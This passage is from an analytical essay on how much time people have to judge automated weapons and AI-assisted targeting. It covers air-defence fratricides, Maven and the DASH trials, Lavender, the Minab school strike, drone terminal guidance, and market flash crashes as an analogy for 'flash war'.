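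The Vincennes crew had minutes to decide and a person approved the engagement, so the case belongs with those in which an officer can judge each target. It counts against the idea that human approval and enough time are sufficient to prevent a mistake. An automatic system might not have done better. A rule that allowed fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but nobody knows what rule this crew would have written that morning, and a broader rule might have made the system fire sooner.

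### Whether supervision is only symbolic

Critics say the operator of such a system is there for show. Hawley, who helped study Patriot for the Army, comes close to agreeing. American policy required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and in his experience developers met the requirement by having little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. After hours of inactivity, the operator has to work out again what is happening in the airspace in a minute or less.

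Hawley also reports that an Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command disciplined nobody in the end, but the proposal shows how a person with a veto can be blamed for an engagement he had little control over.

Defenders of these systems reply that people control them earlier, by choosing the mode, limiting the directions in which the system may fire, setting the criteria for a threat, and ordering it to hold fire. The Tornado case supports this reply. If somebody had narrowed the software's criteria to the missiles Iraq was thought to have, the aircraft would probably not have appeared as a threat, and the change would not have slowed the crew. A ban on automatic fire into the corridor for returning aircraft would have worked in the same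 way, but it would also have made a real missile on that path more likely to get through, since a person would have had to approve the shot.

The chance to control a system earlier matters only if people use it. Nobody had adapted the criteria to Iraq. Before the F/A-18 was lost, a standby order gave commanders a chance to look again, but they lost that chance because of one ambiguous phrase.

Hold-fire orders have a similar weakness. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning Navy jets for Houthi missiles and fired at both. The first crew ejected before the missile hit their jet, and the second missile narrowly missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a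 minute apart, so an order after five minutes was too late to prevent the second, though an immediate one might have done so.

Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, and investigators judged that decision wrong on the information available to him. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF was faulty and that the people on watch didn't know. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Removing automation would not have fixed the IFF or the crew's failure to challenge the captain.

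The critics are right that no one can stop a single engagement that leaves too little time for a veto. They would be wrong to conclude that nobody controls the weapon, because someone chose when to switch it on and can switch it off before the next target. How much that control is worth depends on whether the first mistake would be tolerable, such as a burst wasted on a flock of birds, or unacceptable, such as shooting down an airliner.

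### One missile and a raid

The table below assumes that an officer needs eight seconds to veto and 40 seconds to approve. The one-minute figure for Patriot against an aircraft is official. The other times are estimates from the examples above and would change with the threat.

| System and target | Slack | Timing band and function for one target | What one officer can judge in a simultaneous raid | The rest of the raid |
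|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy, rocket from 100 m | Under 0.33 s | Time for neither; prior authorization | Nothing | Prior authorization |
| Phalanx on automatic, missile at 300 m/s | 15 s | Time only for a veto; veto | 1 veto | Prior authorization in practice |
| Phalanx on automatic, missile at 900 m/s | 3 s | Time for neither; veto on paper | Nothing | Prior authorization in practice |
| Aegis, missile at 300 m/s | 82 s | Time for approval; function depends on the mode | 2 approvals or 10 vetoes | Depends on the mode |
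| Patriot on semi-automatic, aircraft | About 60 s | Time for approval; approval | 1 approval | No launch |
| Patriot on automatic, ballistic missile | 30 s | Time only for a veto; veto | 3 vetoes | Prior authorization in practice |
| Iron Dome, rocket from 10 km | 20 s | Time only for a veto; usually approval | No full approvals | No launch, unless on automatic |

Iron Dome is the only mismatch in which the procedure requires more judgment than the time allows. This may be less serious than it looks, because a rocket's path is easier to predict than a pilot's intentions. But an operator who approves an interception within 20 seconds is mainly accepting the computer's prediction.

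A raid can also saturate the weapon before it saturates the operator. Suppose Phalanx needs three seconds to destroy one missile and turn to the next. A missile at 300 metres per second takes about ten seconds to close from 3,600 to 500 metres, so the gun can deal with three that arrive together. At 900 metres per second it can deal with only one, and removing the operator would not let it stop a second. Its 1,550 rounds last about 21 seconds at the full rate, enough for six engagements before the crew have to reload.

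Hawley accepts that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles calls for a high level of automation, and that an operator who distrusts the machine too much can also lose the battle. He objects to using that level of automation at other times. In Iraq, Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, but it operated under a protocol the Defense Science Board thought suited to heavy missile attacks. A commander who switches to automatic for a raid has to decide when the raid is over, and usually has far more than eight seconds to do so.

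## AI-assisted targeting and drones

Unlike a ship's crew under attack, officers who plan air strikes choose their targets and when to strike them, and many of those targets are buildings that will still be there a week later. But officials describe this work in terms of seconds and machine speed, mainly because software finds and ranks targets for people to approve.

The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Users work on a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. By 2024 US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources.

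### One target through the system

When a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher, Maven makes some of the steps from the photograph to the strike much faster but hardly changes others.

| Step | Who or what does it | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the launcher | A satellite, when its orbit allows | None |
| Notice it in the picture | A vision model draws a yellow box around it | Much faster |
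| Identify it | An analyst confirms or rejects the label | Evidence arrives faster; judgment takes about as long |
| Rank it against other targets | Software sorts, staff review | Hours to minutes |
| Match it with a weapon | Software compares time, distance and fuel; a planner chooses | Faster |
| Check the law and the risk to civilians | Lawyers and specialists | No published saving |
| Approve the strike | A commander | No published saving |
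| Carry it out | A crew | The order travels faster, the weapon doesn't |

Software arguably does more than speed up the second step. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, so without software nobody would have noticed most of what was in them.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, a commander would decide whether an analyst processed 33 times as many targets, with the same few minutes of thought for each, or processed the same number and thought about each for 33 times as long.

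*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in a Pentagon inquiry, reports that the ranking step has become much faster. Staff once needed hours to list proposed targets and work out how each served the aims of the operation, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this in several minutes.

After that, many people still work on each target. Defense One (2026) lists a "weaponeer" who matches it with available munitions, a lawyer who advises the commander, planners who turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff who turn the plan into orders for units. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says AI can help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, but that speedup can hardly apply to the lawyer's advice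 or the missile's flight.

The head of Air Force Special Operations Command gives more specific figures in Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026). He says people used to take 20 to 30 minutes to get a piece of intelligence into a cockpit. Software now converts it to a lower classification level and delivers it in two to three seconds, at least 400 times as fast. He credits the tool with saving "a lot of aircraft". It may well have done so, since a crew about to fly past a missile launcher needs to know within minutes, but the tool speeds up the delivery of intelligence, not the decision to strike.

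CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a hundredfold gain per person. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but doesn't provide the comparison of error rates needed to support this.

### People against software in the DASH trials

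The US Air Force has timed people against software in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for one part of battle management, such as choosing which weapon to use against a target. Military crews then solve simulated problems with and without the tools. A larger version in 2026, called MASH, combined three kinds of tool.

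| Trial | Task | People alone | With software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Respond to problems ranging from strikes to refuelling | Baseline | Seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions | Similar error rates |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a known target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Similar error rates; some options unworkable |
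| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% viable with the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | Analysis unfinished |

In the first trial, the crew worked through one scenario by conventional methods and then a similar one with AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Practice may therefore explain some of the sevenfold gain, but probably not most of it.

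The second trial produced several measures of speed. Major General Robert Claude gave the times in the table to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By his figures, the software delivered its options 120 times sooner than the crew. It also delivered more of them, so the time per option fell by a factor of 400. "400 times faster" is therefore a throughput figure and should at least be labeled as one. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were sixteen times as fast, and one participant put the crew's unaided time at ten minutes rather than Claude's 16. These people may have been timing different parts of the work.

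AI tools can generate more options than an officer has time to review. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, three times as long as the crew in Claude's account took to write three plans of its own. The software ranks the options, so in practice the officer would read only the top few, leaving much of the choice to the software.

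He would also have to find the bad recommendations. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing a sensor that doesn't suit the weather. Such errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

In the third trial, described earlier, the software beat people on quality as well as speed. Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems, put them under stress, and handed them about 20 pages of new material that they tended to forget. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Writing courses of action is only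 one of 13 steps towards a plan that a unit can carry out, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), adds that people had to simulate the effects of weather by hand. It describes the software as "up to 90 percent faster" than people. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1.9 minutes, which doesn't quite match "under one minute".

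MASH is more informative about a whole process, because the output of one tool became the input of the next. The figures in the table come from one air battle manager, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, who had had another week of practice by the time he used the software. If he is right, each task still took about ten minutes. A five- or sixfold gain is large but far smaller than the 120- or 400-fold gain for a single step, as one would expect if people still did roughly a fifth of the original work. Another DASH followed in July 2026, but Henley's account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no timings.

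### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The most quoted figure for human approval time in a real war is 20 seconds per target. It comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call into Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army allegedly used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza for assassination. According to Fortune (2024), the army had previously allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

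An anonymous intelligence officer said that they "would invest 20 seconds for each target" and served only as a rubber stamp, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the AI system reportedly marked 37,000 people as potential targets and was wrong about one in ten.

SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024) reports that the Israeli army denied using AI to create kill lists. The army said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Nover points out that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

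The 20-second figure therefore comes from one person's testimony. The investigation had six sources, which makes it hard to dismiss, but nobody has published logs that show how long officers spent on each name. The army's answer doesn't settle the matter either, because the army described only what its rules require of analysts, and officers may have ignored the rule requiring an independent examination.

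Another Israeli intelligence officer reportedly said that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". Whether it was feasible depends on how long each review takes. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the list would take about 6,200 hours. That is six weeks of work for 26 officers, which is a small number for an army at war. If a proper identification took a full day, 148 officers would need a year, and the officer's claim would be reasonable because the list was so long. Nothing in the reporting suggests that an individual target had to be approved within 20 seconds.

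### Strike volumes in the war with Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. It hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Central Command had counted more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That averages about 320 a day. This is in line with a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

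These totals are fairly consistent, but they mostly come from the side doing the bombing, and they count targets struck, not decisions made. They are also a poor measure of what AI contributed. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the military used the system. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who has a commercial interest in the system, says that compressing a kill chain "from hours to seconds" makes an adversary obsolete.

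The first day's total is especially easy to misread, because nobody had to find 1,000 targets in a day. Thousands of analysts build target lists for possible wars long before they start. The total must also have depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within reach of Iran.

The later rate is a better basis for calculating how many reviewers such a campaign needs. At the upper figure of 500 targets a day, one person spending 20 seconds on each could finish in under three hours. Ten minutes each would take 83 hours a day, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. Two hours each would give a reviewer time to look at recent images, search for nearby schools and hospitals, and talk to a lawyer. That would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people if none of them ever waited for work. A real staff would have to be larger, but still far smaller than the cell of 2,000 that the US military ran in Iraq.

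### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Pentagon investigators had nearly finished their report by the autumn, but in October officials were planning to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The findings known so far come from officials who spoke anonymously.

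By their account, the error was years old. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, and that it had a football pitch and painted walls by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database. In February 2026 staff fed the old entry into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

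People disagree about how much AI had to do with the US strike on the Minab school in Iran. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists in peacetime, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that runs on Anthropic's language model, Claude.

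The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times say that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected that. They don't claim that the software chose the school by itself. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and others may have missed it because they thought Maven was checking the intelligence.

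The officials said haste also contributed, because the order for an overwhelming first strike left less time to finalize targets. But the school had been there for years and wasn't going to move, so Central Command could decide how long to spend checking it.

Central Command also had fewer people to check targets, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. None of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists reviewed the site. Such a review wasn't mandatory, though it had become routine. At two hours per target, examining 1,000 first-day targets would have taken ten people 25 working days and one person 250.

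The officials don't know whether that review would have saved the school. A specialist reading the same database for two hours would have found the same wrong entry, but might have asked about the football pitch after a minute with a recent satellite image. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

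Software might have helped here too, because checking the age of 1,000 entries is tedious and people do it badly when they are in a hurry. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

### Whether a hurried approval counts

Critics argue that an approval given in a few seconds isn't a real one, because the officer can't examine the evidence in that time. He either trusts the software or guesses, and automation bias makes trust more likely. The experts in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* say that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Defense One similarly argues that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can validate the steps.

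Defenders of the process reply that the final signature is only a small part of the human judgment, because analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers and lawyers have already examined the target. A commander who signs in 20 seconds after three weeks of staff work may be approving a target that people have checked thoroughly.

This is a good reply when the earlier checks happened and were independent. Suppose four people check a target and each would miss a certain error one time in five. If they use separate evidence, all four will miss it about once in 625 cases. If they all rely on the same wrong database entry, they may all miss it one time in five, or even every time. The school in Minab went through a process with many stages, but apparently none of them used the evidence that one analyst had recorded in 2019.

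The reply is even weaker for Lavender if the anonymous officers are right. They say the software produced the names and the 20 seconds were most of the human check, so little earlier work supported the approval. The army says analysts examine each target independently, which, if true, would make the 20 seconds much less alarming.

The time spent on the final approval is therefore weak evidence either way. An investigator would learn more by asking who last looked at new evidence about the target, when they did so, and whether they could have removed the target from the list. If nobody had looked since 2017, spending ten minutes on the approval would be no better than spending ten seconds.

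### Drones that fly the last stretch alone

Some Ukrainian attack drones automate a different part of the process, the final approach to the target. A soldier usually flies a small attack drone through a video link, but the link tends to fail close to the target, where jamming is strongest and the drone drops too low to keep radio contact. With terminal guidance, the soldier marks a target, such as a truck, on his screen while the picture is still good. The software stores what the marked patch looks like, finds it again in the next frame, measures how far it is from the centre of the picture and steers to correct the difference. It repeats this many times a second until impact.

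At 20 metres per second, the drone covers the last 400 metres in 20 seconds. If the link survives and the software accepts a veto, the soldier has time to call off the attack. If the link fails, he has made his last decision 20 seconds before impact. Much like an artillery crew that has fired a shell, he then can't react if a family walks out from behind the truck.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected that particular truck. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in the Minab strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, presumably that a person can choose the wrong target and the weapon will then hit it accurately.

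The drone would become fully automated if the software also picked the truck and attacked it without human approval, even if nothing happened faster. The same airframe, camera and steering software could operate with or without that approval, so an outsider who examined a captured drone might not be able to tell which way its owners had used it.

Software can also cross this line by accident. Suppose the marked truck disappears behind smoke and the drone locks on to the next similar shape it sees. If that shape is a different truck, no person chose it as a target. A designer can prevent this by making the drone break off its attack when it loses its target, but the army would then lose some drones that might have found the right truck again.

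Terminal guidance helps a drone hit its target but saves the operator little time. In a ten-minute flight, automating the last 20 seconds frees about 3 percent of his time. He could handle many drones at once only if software also did the flying and searching, and even then he could still approve the targets. If ten drones each found one target every ten minutes, he would get one request a minute on average, and 30-second approvals would keep him busy half the time. Jamming is a better reason than speed to leave him out, but there are other ways to counter it. For example, both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control until impact but limits range and adds weight.

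### Too many targets, seldom too little time

Reaction time does matter for some targets. The launcher beside the warehouse may drive away ten minutes after a satellite detects it. If it takes eight minutes to find and identify the launcher and match it with a weapon, and the weapon needs one minute to arrive, the officer has one minute to approve the strike. If software cuts the eight minutes to two, he has seven minutes to think, unless his commander responds by demanding a faster approval. Brodka's "velocity gap" is most convincing for targets like this.

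Most of the targets discussed here, including the school, the bases around it and the people named on a list, could have been struck hours or days later. The approvals were short because there were so many targets. In AI-assisted targeting, the limit on human judgment is therefore usually throughput rather than reaction time. The officers who approve strikes will be short of time even when targets stay put, unless commanders add reviewers, start the checks earlier or strike fewer targets in a day.

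## Automated systems reacting to each other: markets and cyber operations

A missile's flight time sets the deadline for a ship's crew, while a targeting staff can mostly set its own. When two automated systems react to each other, each observes the other's latest action and responds, and the cycle can run as fast as their computers and the connection between them allow. Stock markets have worked this way for years. Because exchanges record every trade, researchers have been able to look for the point at which people can no longer keep up.

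### A human limit in stock prices

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012; later version in *Scientific Reports*, 2013) looked for very fast price moves between 2006 and 2011. It counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, and it counted a rise that met the same conditions as a spike. It found 18,520 such events, or about 14 per trading day. In one, a share lost 14 percent of its price in 25 milliseconds, about a ninth of the time an average person needs to press a button.

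The figures for human limits come from earlier research. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and an ordinary person needs about a second to notice something and react.

Johnson and colleagues reasoned that if people influence the longer jumps but not the shorter ones, the two should differ statistically. Over longer periods, the sizes of price moves follow a power law, in which the number of moves above a given size falls by the same factor each time that size doubles. If 1,000 moves exceed 1 percent and 250 exceed 2 percent, for example, about 62 should exceed 4 percent. They calculated how well a power law fitted the sizes of jumps that lasted at least a minimum duration, then lowered the minimum and repeated the calculation.

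The power law fitted very well when the researchers included only jumps lasting more than one second. As they included shorter jumps, the fit quickly broke down, at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They concluded that people drop out at around these durations, leaving an "all-machine phase" in which only algorithms move prices. They suggested that the limit is lower for crashes because most investors own shares and so respond to a fall as fast as they can, while a rise is less urgent.

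They also built a model to explain why machines on their own would produce more jumps. Each trader in the model remembers the last few price moves and follows whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. If traders remember m moves, there are 2^(m+1) strategies, so a memory of three moves allows 16. Eight traders will seldom share a strategy, and their orders partly cancel out. With 1,600 traders, about 100 share each strategy and buy or sell together. If 100 traders each tossed a coin to choose between buying and selling, one side would typically outnumber the other by about ten, but if they all followed the same rule, the imbalance would be 100.

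Johnson and colleagues assume that algorithms have to be simple to be fast, and therefore crowd into a few strategies, while people add variety. Their model shows how crowding could cause price jumps, but it doesn't test whether people prevent crowding.

The change may not mark a human limit, for two reasons. First, jumps of 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as jumps of 900 to 1,000, so the samples of longer jumps were much smaller. Small samples rarely give strong evidence against a power law, which may account for some of the good fit above one second. Johnson and colleagues say that other statistical measures show the same change, so sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. Second, the chess figure is an odd match because it covers only the time the grandmaster takes to see the problem. A trader that quick would notice a 650-millisecond crash just as it ended,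 and would still have to place an order.

### One large order can look like a fast exchange

A single order can also meet the conditions for a crash. Suppose buyers have offered to take 100 shares at each of eleven prices, from $20.00 down to $19.80 in steps of two cents. If somebody sells 1,100 shares at whatever price he can get, his order uses up all eleven offers. The price ticks down ten times and falls 1 percent within a few milliseconds. But the seller may have spent an hour deciding, and no other trader reacted. We therefore can't tell from how long a crash lasts how quickly anybody made a decision.

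In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found 5,529 price jumps in large American stocks in 2007 and 2008. A single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 percent in 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, and by the full 0.8 percent in 40 percent of the crashes and 45 percent of the spikes. They concluded that their results do not support Johnson and colleagues' reading.

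Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they had to space the trades evenly within each second and allow jumps of up to two seconds. Their result shows that many jumps can happen without a rapid exchange between machines, but it doesn't show that people caused them, because a large order may also come from an algorithm.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied the jumps in the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011. They blame market rules and attribute much of the problem to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader buy or sell on one exchange without waiting for it to check prices on the others. According to Braun and colleagues, these orders started about 68 percent of the jumps in that study. If so, regulators could prevent many jumps by changing what an order is allowed to do, without slowing trading.

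Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used more precise times for 100 heavily traded stocks in each of two later years. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, although 444 of the 2021 jumps came from American Airlines shares on one day in January, during a surge of buying. In both years, the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before the average jump began. Large changes in the quoted price also tended to occur with small trading volumes. Both findings suggest few offers were available, so even a modest order could move the price a long way.

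Most of the jumps came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when traders cancel many of their offers. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think a typical jump comes from a shortage of offers rather than from traders responding quickly to each other, though they don't rule out other causes. They count the changes in the price gap before each jump but don't measure how long those changes took, so it remains possible that fast algorithms withdrew the offers.

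Neither Braun nor Henrichs repeated the test of how jump sizes vary with duration. The changes at 650 and 950 milliseconds still need an explanation, but thin markets and large orders make human reaction time a much less convincing one. The 650-millisecond figure is therefore a poor measure of when people lose control of a market, and an even worse one for a weapon.

### From flash crash to flash war

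On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 9 percent in five minutes and then recovered much of the loss. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that automated forces could produce a "flash war" in a similar way. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he describes a future front with thousands of drones on each side responding to the enemy's behaviour. People could change the drones' general guidance, like a coach on the sidelines, but couldn't intervene as events happened. He thinks it may take several decades for such a front to emerge.

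He argues that if one side speeds up by removing people from its decisions, the other feels pressure to do the same, even if it distrusts its own machines. Each side can test its software only against guesses about the enemy's, so nobody knows how the two will interact. If the two systems respond to each other aggressively, the fighting may escalate before anyone understands what started it.

The rules each side gives its weapons determine whether an exchange grows, and the speed of the responses determines how long people have to stop it. Suppose each response takes two seconds and is 20 percent larger than the attack that provoked it. After eight seconds, about as long as an officer might need to veto a response, the responses are twice the size of the first attack. After a minute they are 237 times its size, if both sides still have enough weapons. With an hour between responses, the exchange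 would take 30 hours to grow that much, and leaders would have time to stop it. If each response were instead 20 percent smaller than the attack that provoked it, the two-second exchange would die out within a minute.

In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre adds that many copies of one weapon can fail in the same way at the same time, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Such simultaneous failures resemble the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model, and they would make an unintended exchange larger from the start.

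Scharre also mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov had only minutes to decide what to report. He doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and ground radars detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. A system programmed to retaliate would have needed some way to discount its own sensor readings, and Scharre thinks that would have been hard to program.

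The market comparison combines two kinds of event, which weakens it. The sub-second jumps are too fast for people to respond to, but they directly affect only single stocks and are milder than large crashes, as *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* points out. The 2010 crash did far more damage, but Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow?*, puts its length at roughly 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. People had time to act, and some made the crash worse by selling. No market disaster on the scale of 2010 has ended before anyone could respond.

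Prices also tend to recover, because traders have a reason to buy a share when it becomes unusually cheap. In Braun and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the jumps had almost reversed after a single trade, though about 30 percent had recovered less than a fifth of the change even much later. Exchanges also cancelled some of the trades made during the 2010 crash. The sinking of a ship can't be undone, and it gives the side that lost the ship a reason to strike back.

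Markets are in some ways an easier case than war because traders use the same exchange, follow the same rules and mostly want the exchange to keep working, whereas armed forces hide their methods and try to confuse each other's sensors. The comparison therefore gives a plausible reason to worry about a flash war, but no way to estimate how likely one is.

The flight time of physical weapons also slows the exchange. A missile that flies at 900 metres per second needs more than five minutes to cover 300 kilometres. If each side waits to see what an attack has hit before it responds, people may have several minutes between rounds, but they have much less time if each side's software responds to the other's launches.

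### Whether a war can have a trading halt

Stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices move too far too quickly. The New York Stock Exchange introduced these "circuit breakers" for the whole market after the crash of October 1987, and American exchanges added them for single stocks after 2010. A computer can trigger the halt faster than a person could react. People then have some minutes to find out what happened before trading resumes.

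In 2016 the American exchange IEX introduced a much shorter delay to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. Orders pass through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which holds them up by 350 microseconds. A person would need about 660 times as long just to press a button. Johnson wrote at the time that nobody knew how such delays would affect the market as a whole.

Scharre sees "no good way" to copy trading halts in war, because nobody can impose a pause on both sides. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) also warns that battlefields lack such fail-safes. An exchange can stop all trading without the traders' consent because every trade passes through its computers, but no authority has similar control over two opposing armies.

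Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton accept this difficulty but propose a treaty to get round it. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, they suggest an "escalation metric" based on how quickly the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon increases. Every military AI system would have to include a breaker. If the metric rose too fast, the breakers would pause or reduce offensive action on both sides while surveillance continued, so commanders could see what was happening.

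They concede that an aggressor might take what it wants while staying below the limit, and that defenders might lose some battles during a pause. They would accept those defeats to prevent a wider war, but a government under attack might not. The two sides would also count fighters and fronts differently, and either could deliberately trigger a pause when it was losing. The three cite the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors can look for chemicals and factories, but a government could change its software an hour after inspectors left.

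A breaker on one's own weapons is more practical. A commander could let a group of drones make five attacks and then require a person to approve any more. This needs no agreement with the enemy and limits how much his own side can add to an exchange. White's automatic circuit-breakers, discussed earlier, would work in a similar way. The commander could exempt fire at incoming missiles, so his forces could still protect themselves while they paused attacks on the launchers. He would lose some opportunities if the enemy's attack was genuine, but gain time to find out whether it was.

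### Cyber operations and the comprehension barrier

Scharre's concern applies more directly to cyber operations, since no missile has to travel between the two sides. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, describes cyberwarfare as "already moving at machine speed" in a summary of the interview. According to Gizmodo, Johnson worries that the all-machine phase he saw in markets could spread to cyberwarfare.

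In *Supremacy by Accelerated Warfare through the Comprehension Barrier and Beyond*, Kallberg (2018) argues that a state seeking to dominate cyberspace should operate so fast that its opponent can't understand what is happening. He thinks just adding more tools and attacks is unlikely to achieve this dominance. He calls the point where the opponent loses understanding the "comprehension barrier". Beyond it, the slower side has nothing accurate to observe, so it can't orient itself, make a useful decision or act with any effect. Kallberg wants to remove the enemy's OODA loop rather than get inside it, as Boyd proposed.

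He argues that this is especially likely in cyberspace, because attackers can hide who they are, computers act quickly, and targets move. By the time a defender identifies a hostile server, the attacker may have abandoned it. Organisation also matters, because a skilled force whose members are afraid to act without orders may be slower than a less skilled force whose members can decide for themselves.

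In Kallberg's sequence, human deliberation fails first, followed by prior authorization and machine learning. Deliberation would fail because it is too slow, but a rule set in advance doesn't become slower when the enemy speeds up. A program authorized to disconnect any computer that starts encrypting files at an unusual rate can do so as quickly as its sensors allow. The rule is more likely to fail because the attacker does something it doesn't cover. Speed makes this worse, since the attack may succeed many times before anyone rewrites the rule.

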